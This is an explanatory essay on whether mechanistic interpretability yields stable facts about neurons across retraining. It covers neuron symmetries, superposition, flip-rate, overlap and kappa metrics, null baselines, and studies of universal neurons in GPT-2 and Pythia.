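# Can mechanistic interpretability establish stable facts about neurons, and is there a ceiling on what it can explain?

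## What would a stable fact about a neuron be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. The field exists because developers don't write that computation themselves. They choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's weights) until the network performs well. The developers mostly cannot say why the resulting network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the task as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

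Some early researchers treated single neurons as the parts of a network. They took the idea from neuroscience, whose "neuron doctrine" holds that the individual nerve cell is the basic unit of the nervous system. They reported findings such as "this neuron detects curves". A finding like this might describe something that any network of the same kind would learn, or it might describe only the one set of weights they studied.

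### The parts and the tools

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the classic MLP block as

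Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the incoming vector and Δh is what the block adds to it. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of h with that row, adds a bias from b₁, and passes the sum through the activation function σ to get its activation for that token. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then scales its outgoing weights, the matching column of W₂, by its activation and adds the result to h.

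A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean" or "the subject is plural". Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A feature represented by one neuron is the special case where the pattern has a single non-zero entry. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a given behaviour.

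To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its contribution by setting its activation to zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model reads "the capital of France is" while a researcher inserts a component's activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about the country. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

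Researchers who suspect that neurons are the wrong parts to study train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) approximates the activation vector x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength on that input. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The paper studies a small language model with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Training an SAE also depends on a random seed, so its features, like neurons, may not recur when the seed changes.

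### What can be said about a neuron

The simplest statements about a neuron describe what it responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers often choose such a label by collecting the inputs that activate the neuron most and looking for what they have in common.

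To establish what a neuron causes, researchers have to intervene on it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to name the capital of the state containing a given city. This requires an unstated middle step, identifying the state. They found small sets of neurons that encode the step from city to state. When they steered those neurons, by changing their activations by hand, the model's answer changed.

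Saying that a neuron belongs to a circuit describes its place among other neurons. The same study identified a circuit for subject-verb agreement. For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues took 300 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the model's preference for one verb form over the other, kept the top scorers, and set the rest to their average activation. On 40 held-out pairs per type, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 reproduced the intact model's preference almost perfectly. They counted one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two members, so a claim that a neuron is in the circuit must also specify the position.

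One of these statements can be true of a neuron while another is false. A neuron might fire on every plural noun without affecting later layers, in which case its label would be right but it would have no causal role. Ablating a neuron that does contribute to the output may also change little if other components compensate for the loss. And circuit membership depends on a cut-off, so a neuron just below it may have nearly the same effect as one just above it.

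### What might change around it

Retraining is the harshest change. Researchers train the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data), then look for the same facts in the new network.

A less demanding test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the inputs, by rewording the prompt or using new test data. Labels can change even then. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which examined BERT, an early language model from Google. Human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same direction in BERT's activations, depending on which data set supplied the examples that activated it most strongly.

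A feature's apparent meaning can also change when the network and data stay fixed but the analyst changes a setting. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice of collecting all images that activate a feature above some threshold. For a rare feature, most of these images lie just above the threshold, so shifting it slightly can change much of the collection and alter the feature's apparent meaning. The argument is mathematical, and the effect was modest in the paper's controlled test, where raising a target activation of between 5 and 7 by 0.08 moved 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of the probability in a two-dimensional toy distribution. Researchers measure all such changes with flip rates, the probability that a stated conclusion changes between two runs, inputs or analyses.

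A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. The weights of a frozen network do not change, so if ablating neuron 2,117 in its fourteenth layer spoils verb agreement on a given test set, anyone who has the file and repeats the procedure will get the same result, today or next year. That result is a fact about the frozen network, but it does not establish what neuron 2,117 does in a retrained copy, or whether any neuron in the copy has the same function.

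The narrow fact is enough for an auditor who wants to know why one deployed model misbehaves, because the auditor only needs to understand that model's neurons. Someone who wants to know how networks learn grammar, or to keep a monitoring tool working on the next version of a model, needs the fact to hold in other models too. Barez and colleagues warn that if separately trained networks converge on the same broad algorithm but implement it differently, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

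### Why a neuron's number means nothing

We have to remove one trivial source of instability before we can measure anything interesting. We can illustrate it with a layer of three ReLU neurons that takes one number x as input and adds up their three contributions.

| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x) | 2 | 4 |
| B | ReLU(x − 1) | −3 | −3 |
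| C | ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0 |

The output at x = 2 is 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. If we store the neurons in the order B, A, C, moving each neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the output is unchanged for every x. Three neurons allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. These give six different lists of weights that compute the same function. The statement "neuron 1 switches on when x exceeds 1" is true of BAC and BCA and false of the other four.

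A layer's n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's function, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. For the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model, the number of possible orders has 1,167 digits.

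Training does nothing to single out one of them. In the usual set-up the initial weights come from the same random distribution for every position in the layer, and the learning rule treats all positions alike. If two independent runs did happen to learn exactly A, B and C, the chance that all three would land in the same places is one in six. (Further training of an existing network is another matter, since it starts from neurons that already have their places.)

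Neurons in a ReLU layer can also be rescaled. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. With α = 10, neuron B becomes ReLU(10x − 10) with an outgoing weight of −0.3. Its activation at x = 2 rises from 1 to 10, but its contribution stays at −3. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling needs this proportionality and fails for common alternatives such as sigmoid and tanh.

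So the raw size of an activation is a poor basis for comparing ReLU neurons, whether across runs or within a layer. Other quantities don't depend on scale. At any scale, neuron B switches on above x = 1, and setting it to zero at x = 2 removes its contribution of −3 from the output. We can therefore describe what a neuron responds to and what it causes without mentioning its position or units.

In some ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only ways to change the weights without changing the network's input-output behaviour. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the input-output behaviour of such a network is often enough to reconstruct its neurons, up to order and scale. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that a non-negligible share of weight settings has this property, provided that every layer is at least as wide as the input. Its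 results also suggest that the property becomes rarer as depth grows.

For well-behaved networks of this kind, the function determines the neurons, but this guarantee covers only networks that compute exactly the same function. Two training runs practically never produce such networks. They produce networks that roughly agree on the tested data, and the neurons in those networks can still differ considerably. A claim that might survive retraining therefore can't identify a neuron by its index. It has to take a form like "some neuron in this layer switches on for plural subjects, and removing it damages agreement". Testing that claim requires pairing neurons from two runs by what they do, which makes the choice of pairing method another analysis setting.

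### Why study single neurons at all

Despite this freedom in the weights, it makes sense to pick out individual neurons because ReLU acts on each one separately. If two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, ReLU returns 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, then rotating back, gives a different result. The first rotation turns (1, −1) into (√2, 0), ReLU leaves that unchanged, and the return rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering or rescaling a layer's neurons can therefore leave the network's output unchanged, but mixing them cannot.

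The coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input, are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues explain that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. They say that the neurons of a layer, by contrast, form a "privileged basis", which makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron has a meaning, though the answer may still be no.

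Neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an Inception image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Even in a single frozen network, the label given to a polysemantic neuron can depend on the test data. If a test set included Korean text but no citations, dialogue or HTTP requests, an analyst could reasonably label the language-model neuron a Korean detector.

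The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can store two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct as long as the features are never active together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one in ten thousand, so doubling the storage causes few errors. Elhage and colleagues saw such opposed pairs arise in training. Given five features and two dimensions, their toy model kept only the two most important features when the features were frequently active, and stored more of them, with some interference, when they were rarely active.

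Superposition would make it harder to establish facts about individual neurons that hold across training runs. If there are more features than neurons, the features have to share neurons, and two runs could learn the same features but distribute them over the neurons differently. No reordering or rescaling would then make the two sets of neurons match.

How much superposition real language models contain is still uncertain, and Barez and colleagues still class its presence in them as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Because training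 reduces the loss, the neuron comes to fire for two features even though the model has no superposition.

Arora and colleagues have recently renewed the case for using neurons as units of analysis. They traced circuits through the individual neurons of the MLP blocks instead of through the blocks' outputs, where no coordinate is privileged, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better scoring method, neuron circuits for verb agreement were about as sparse as the circuits they built from SAE features. This is good evidence that neurons are a workable unit for describing a particular trained network on a particular task. They did not test whether a second training run would produce a similar hundred neurons.

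## How is instability measured?

Suppose someone trains the model again, repeats the verb-agreement analysis and gets a second set of about a hundred neurons. The right measure of agreement between two runs depends on whether they produce a ranking of components, a conclusion stated in words, a set of neurons or connections, or a record of which prompts a circuit gets right. Each measure has its own expected score for results that agree only by chance.

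### Rank flips

Researchers often rank components by how much the output changes when they ablate each one. Take two neurons, A and B, and assume for now that we can recognise them in every retrained network. Across training seeds, ablating A costs 0.30 units of performance on average and ablating B costs 0.20, so the mean difference D is 0.10. The difference varies from one network to the next with a standard deviation s of 0.20. If it follows a normal distribution, the probability that one retrained network puts B above A is

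p = Φ(−D/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here D/s is 0.5, so p is 0.31. Two independently retrained networks disagree when one reverses the order and the other doesn't, which has probability 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43.

Papers use "flip rate" for both numbers. Both reach 0.5 when the two neurons are equally important on average, though a rate counted over a small sample of pairs can be slightly higher. For example, if 30 networks split 15 to 15 on which neuron is more important, 225 of the 435 possible pairs disagree, a rate of 0.517.

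The formula for p comes from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose main result is a theorem about ranking input features. They tested it mostly on tree-based models, so their checks cover columns of data rather than neurons. On one medical data set, a standard test found no clear departure from normality in 412 of 435 feature pairs. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets, the formula predicted flips well when D/s was at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted a flip rate of 0.40, but the observed rate was 0.18, so it exaggerates instability for the closest pairs. It can also fail when importance is all or nothing, as when a method either selects a component or gives it zero, and it is then better to count the flips directly.

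A statistically significant difference between two means doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The usual test statistic is Z = D/(s/√M), where M is the number of trained networks, and it grows with M even if the networks still rank the pair differently. With D/s = 0.5 and 25 networks, Z is 2.5, which is above the conventional threshold of 1.96, yet about three networks in ten reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues recommend treating a pair as stable once Z passes 1.96, but by their formula, a pair that only just passes with 25 networks has a flip rate of about 35 per cent.

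### Conclusion flips

Other studies compare conclusions, such as "the early layers do this". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, defines the flip rate as the probability that two different analyses, drawn at random, reach different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses and nᵢ is the number that reach conclusion i. If 100 analyses split 50, 30 and 20, the sum is 50 × 49 + 30 × 29 + 20 × 19 = 3,700. Dividing by 100 × 99 = 9,900 gives 0.37, the probability that two analyses chosen at random agree, so F is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

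That sounds like severe disagreement, and it is close to the maximum possible with three conclusions. With k possible conclusions and many analyses, F cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two conclusions, 0.67 for three and 0.89 for nine. Merging categories can lower F even if no analyst changes their conclusion. If we treat the second and third conclusions above as one, the split becomes 50 to 50 and F falls to 0.51. A published flip rate means little unless we know k and how the author defined the categories.

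The same idea works for changes to the input. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find the word whose removal most reduces a classifier's confidence, then edit the text slightly and repeat the search. Their flip rate is the share of texts for which the top word changes. If it changes in 40 of 200 texts, the rate is 0.20.

Some of those changes may be legitimate, because an edit that changes the model's answer should probably change the explanation too. So Zhang and colleagues also compute the rate for only the texts where the prediction stayed the same. If the prediction stayed the same for 170 of the 200 texts and the top word changed in 17 of those, the rate is 0.10. Here k is roughly the number of words in the text, so picking a word at random twice from a 20-word sentence would give a flip rate of 0.95.

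### Overlap between circuits

A circuit is a set, so the natural comparison is the Jaccard overlap, the number of members that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits each have 200 connections (usually called edges) and share 50 of them, they have 350 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index (J) is 50/350, or 0.14. This figure can make the circuits seem less similar than they are, since a quarter of each circuit's edges also appear in the other.

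To judge whether an overlap of 0.14 is high, we can compare it with the overlap of two random circuits. If each has k of the model's E edges, they share k²/E edges on average, and their union has about 2k − k²/E. Dividing the shared edges by the union gives an overlap of about k/(2E − k). Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. For circuits of 200 edges, the random overlap is 0.003, so 0.14 is about 46 times chance. But almost any systematic procedure would beat chance when it is this low. For circuits of 10,000 edges, the random overlap is 0.18, so 0.14 would be below chance.

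In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compare only circuits with the same target number of edges. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the six pairwise overlaps. Each circuit appears in three of the six overlaps, so the values are not independent and their standard deviation can't be read as if it came from six separate experiments. Mahale avoids this problem by resampling whole analyses rather than pairs when estimating uncertainty.

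### Agreement beyond chance

Two circuits with no edges in common might still do the same job. To find out, researchers run each circuit alone on the same prompts and record where it gives the right answer. The share of prompts on which the two circuits are both right or both wrong is their raw agreement, but accurate circuits agree often even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

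κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Suppose each circuit is right on 80 of 100 prompts. Unrelated circuits would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. If the circuits agree on 70 prompts, κ = (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.06, which means their agreement is barely above chance. A κ of 1 would mean they succeed and fail on exactly the same prompts.

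In Mahale's data, raw agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.92 as circuit size and accuracy increased, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed below 0.05 at every size. When circuits are very accurate, however, κ can depend on only a few errors. If two circuits are each right on 99 of 100 prompts and fail on different ones, they agree on 98 prompts, and the two failures bring κ to about −0.01. A low κ between very accurate circuits is therefore reliable only if the test set is large.

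### Matching neurons across networks

The standard way to find a neuron's counterpart in a retrained network is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. For activations aₜ and bₜ on input t, with means ā and b̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

In this invented example, neuron A belongs to the first network and neurons X and Y to the second.

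| Token | A | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| books | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| runs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| parents | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation with A | – | 1.00 | −0.51 |

X is the match for A. Its activations are half the size of A's, but correlation doesn't depend on scale. X's position in the other layer doesn't matter either, because we compare A with every neuron in that layer.

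A real comparison computes r for every pair of neurons over many thousands of tokens. The analyst then either matches each neuron to its best partner, so several neurons may share one, or requires one-to-one pairs, which usually lowers the scores.

A high correlation shows only that neurons in two networks respond alike on the tested inputs, and they may still affect their networks' outputs differently. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because the second network may represent the same feature across several neurons.

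Correlation is especially unreliable for neurons that rarely fire. If A and X each fire on only one token in the test set, and it happens to be the same token, r is 1 because of a single coincidence.

### Mixing circuits of different sizes

Suppose 50 analyses yield small circuits and all conclude "late layers", while another 50 yield large circuits and all conclude "early layers". The pooled flip rate is 0.51, yet no two analyses with the same circuit size disagree. If analysts are free to choose the size, the disagreement is real and 0.51 is the right number. If a standard fixed the size, the flip rate would be zero. One can separate the two cases by counting only pairs from the same size group:

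F_within = 1 − Σ n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ n_g(n_g − 1)

where n_g is the number of analyses in group g and n_gc is the number of those that reach conclusion c.

Pooling circuits of different sizes can reverse a comparison. In Mahale's pooled results, descriptions of the discovered circuits flipped in 73.2 per cent of pairs, against 67.7 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component of GPT-2 small, so its description never flips, and about 45 per cent of the circuits were that large. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, descriptions of the discovered ones flipped in 27 per cent of pairs and those of the random ones in 42 per cent.

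Jaccard overlap has the same problem. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, J is only 0.1 even though the two analyses are compatible.

### Choosing the matching threshold

Whether a neuron counts as recurring depends on the correlation threshold a researcher chooses. Suppose ten neurons have correlations with their best partners of 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.30. Eight of them recur with a threshold of 0.5, five with 0.7, and two with 0.9. A researcher could therefore report from the same data that most neurons are stable or that few are.

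The best protection is to publish the whole distribution of correlations, or to set the threshold before seeing that distribution. Researchers who do neither can recompute the result with other thresholds. Mahale's conclusions depended partly on the thresholds that sorted circuits into size classes, so he recalculated the flip rate with nine other ways of sorting them. The rate stayed between 70 and 77 per cent, so the result didn't depend on his original choice of thresholds.

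### Leaving out the null baseline

A threshold also needs to be set relative to a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure reaches when there is nothing specific to find. Over 100 independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons is typically within about 0.1 of zero, but the best of 512 unrelated candidates will reach about 0.3 because there are so many to choose from. Among real neurons, the best match scores higher still, even when it isn't a counterpart, because many neurons respond to the same broad properties, such as how common a word is.

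*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally for such baselines. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 10,000 locations at the 5 per cent level gives 500 false alarms on average.

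The paper reproduces the effect in BERT with all its weights randomised. Some of the network's internal activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, predicted the sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect which words were there. The paper cites similar reports about sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Correcting for multiple tests removes correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't help when a score is far above guessing yet no better than a randomised network's.

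The proposed remedy is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p̂ = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, a finding that beats all of them gets p̂ = 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy matches it, p̂ rises to 0.095 and the finding is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, using 20 randomised networks for each. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed the test.

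The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, so the test measured what the later layers add. The final layers beat the baseline, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper says random layers make the location harder to read out, yet reports a higher R² after those layers (about 0.38) than for the embeddings alone (about 0.12).

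These demonstrations are small, with only 20 copies. Correcting for BERT's 12 layers would require a p̂ of about 0.004, which is impossible with fewer than 239 copies. The sentiment result means that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT's layers hold learned information about sentiment, but it doesn't prove that they hold none.

Even so, the argument exposes a gap in every measure above. A probe might find sentiment in the same layer after every retraining, giving a flip rate of zero, and find it just as well in untrained networks. The finding would be stable but would reveal nothing about what training produced. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence about what training produced until the probe has also been run on untrained networks as a baseline.

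The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, while keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers contribute. For a claim about individual neurons, the most relevant baseline on the paper's list is a random rotation of the activations, which preserves the layer's information but mixes the neurons together. If the rotated coordinates match across networks as closely as the neurons do, the match isn't evidence for treating neurons as units.

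Baselines also vary from run to run. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares ablating selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. Each original comparison used one random draw, so the study added eight more for each of its models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point, and the original draw was typical. In Pythia 1B, the large effect of ablating random heads depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The study recommends at least five draws whenever a random control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction.

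## Do the same neurons reappear when a network is retrained?

When researchers retrain a language model from a different random seed, most of the original's neurons have no close counterpart in the new model. The most thorough comparison found counterparts for 1 to 5 per cent of them. In the early layers of image networks, a much larger share of neurons have counterparts.

### Early comparisons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks had the same architecture, with five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image), and differed only in their random initial weights. Their accuracy ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent.

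The researchers ran all four networks on the same images and correlated each unit (the output of one filter) with every unit in the same layer of another network. The share of units with no correlation above 0.5 varied widely by layer.

| Convolutional layer | Units | No match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues also forced the units into one-to-one pairs, and some of the matches became much worse. They suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network uses six filters for faces and the other uses five, the sixth filter has to be paired with an almost unrelated one.

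Some of the unmatched units may therefore correspond to groups of units in the other network. The researchers tested this by predicting each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. Good predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had failed. They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them among units differently, though the evidence for this is good only in the first two layers.

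Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that 40 to 60 per cent of the "most important interpretable units" differed between seeds. This figure sometimes appears alongside the result above, but the units were words in the input, so it does not measure how many neurons recur. The researchers trained text classifiers of two older types with ten seeds each, and ranked the words in each text by their importance to the prediction. In one example, two networks classified the same text correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Retraining can therefore change the apparent reasons for a prediction without changing the prediction.

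### GPT-2 trained five times

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the same neurons reappear when a language model is retrained. They used five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M, a model from another family. They recorded every MLP neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text. Then they correlated each neuron in one reference copy with every neuron in the other four copies of the same size. For GPT2-medium, each of these four comparisons covered almost ten billion pairs of neurons.

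With 98,304 candidates, some high correlations will arise by chance, so the researchers used a rotated baseline. They repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The excess correlation of neuron i is

eᵢ = ¼ Σₘ (Rᵢₘ − Bᵢₘ)

where Rᵢₘ is its best correlation with a real neuron in model m, Bᵢₘ is its best correlation with a rotated coordinate, and the sum covers the four other models. Suppose a neuron's best real correlations are 0.90, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.80, and its best rotated ones are 0.30, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.30. The averages are 0.86 and 0.30, so the excess is 0.56. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, so this one passes. A neuron with an average real correlation of 0.75 and the same baseline would fail.

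| Model | MLP neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

(The paper gives 1.23 per cent for GPT2-medium, but its count of 1,253 neurons works out to 1.27 per cent.) The widely quoted "1 to 5 per cent" rounds these figures.

Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same, the most favourable conditions they could choose, so their result should be a rough upper limit on how often neurons recur when more is changed. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar retrained copy than in the least similar one, so whether a neuron recurs seems to depend mostly on the neuron and not on which two copies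 we compare.

The count of universal neurons probably overstates how many distinct kinds of neuron recur. Many of these neurons have near duplicates in their own network, including 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Several duplicates can match the same neuron in another network, because the method doesn't require one-to-one pairs.

### What the recurring neurons do

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and to be silent on most tokens, with occasional strong activations. This is what we'd expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons, measured before the activation function, tend to follow a bell curve.

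Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort the universal neurons. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains. They found these main families.

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
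| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text |
| Syntax | A grammatical property, such as negation or the plural |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Japan |

Unigram neurons were the most common and were mostly in the first two layers. Universal alphabet neurons existed for 18 of the 26 letters. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found similar neurons that detect single tokens and short phrases in the early layers of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. This is evidence that these families of neurons are not limited to GPT-2, although the paper doesn't match individual neurons to those in GPT-2.

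The tests above concern what activates a neuron, but Gurnee and colleagues also looked at outgoing weights to see how neurons affect the prediction. Some neurons in later layers raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, but near the end the ones that lower probabilities outnumber them. This pattern was very similar in all five copies of GPT2-medium, and largely the same in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. So a claim about a layer's neurons as a population can hold after retraining even when most claims about individual neurons don't.

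A few neurons in GPT-2 regulate the model's confidence. Just before predicting a token, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. An "entropy neuron" adds a large vector in a direction that hardly affects any token's score. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the vector and, with it, the token scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 per cent without changing the tokens' order.

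When the researchers set one such neuron's activation to higher values, the predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. In some cases, however, a higher activation made the predictions more certain, so the account is incomplete. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later studied these neurons in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and also described them as working through LayerNorm.

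Other neurons can switch off an attention head by pushing its attention towards the first token of the text. Heads often attend to this token, which for most heads contributes very little to the output. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output from that token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that several neurons were reducing a head's output in this way, because the output grew when they deleted the neuron's contribution.

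### When recurring neurons appear, and whether they matter

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025) followed five GPT2-small models through training. They measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens at checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) taken after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of training.

| Training completed | Neurons with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
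|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons had already appeared a quarter of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 per cent were. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of neurons that count as universal, but nearly nine in ten neurons fail even the easiest version of the test.

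This is only a partial replication. The models come from the same public set of training runs that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the study checks the measurement but adds no new seeds. It also applies the threshold to each pair of models separately and then averages the shares, so its 5.71 per cent isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16 per cent.

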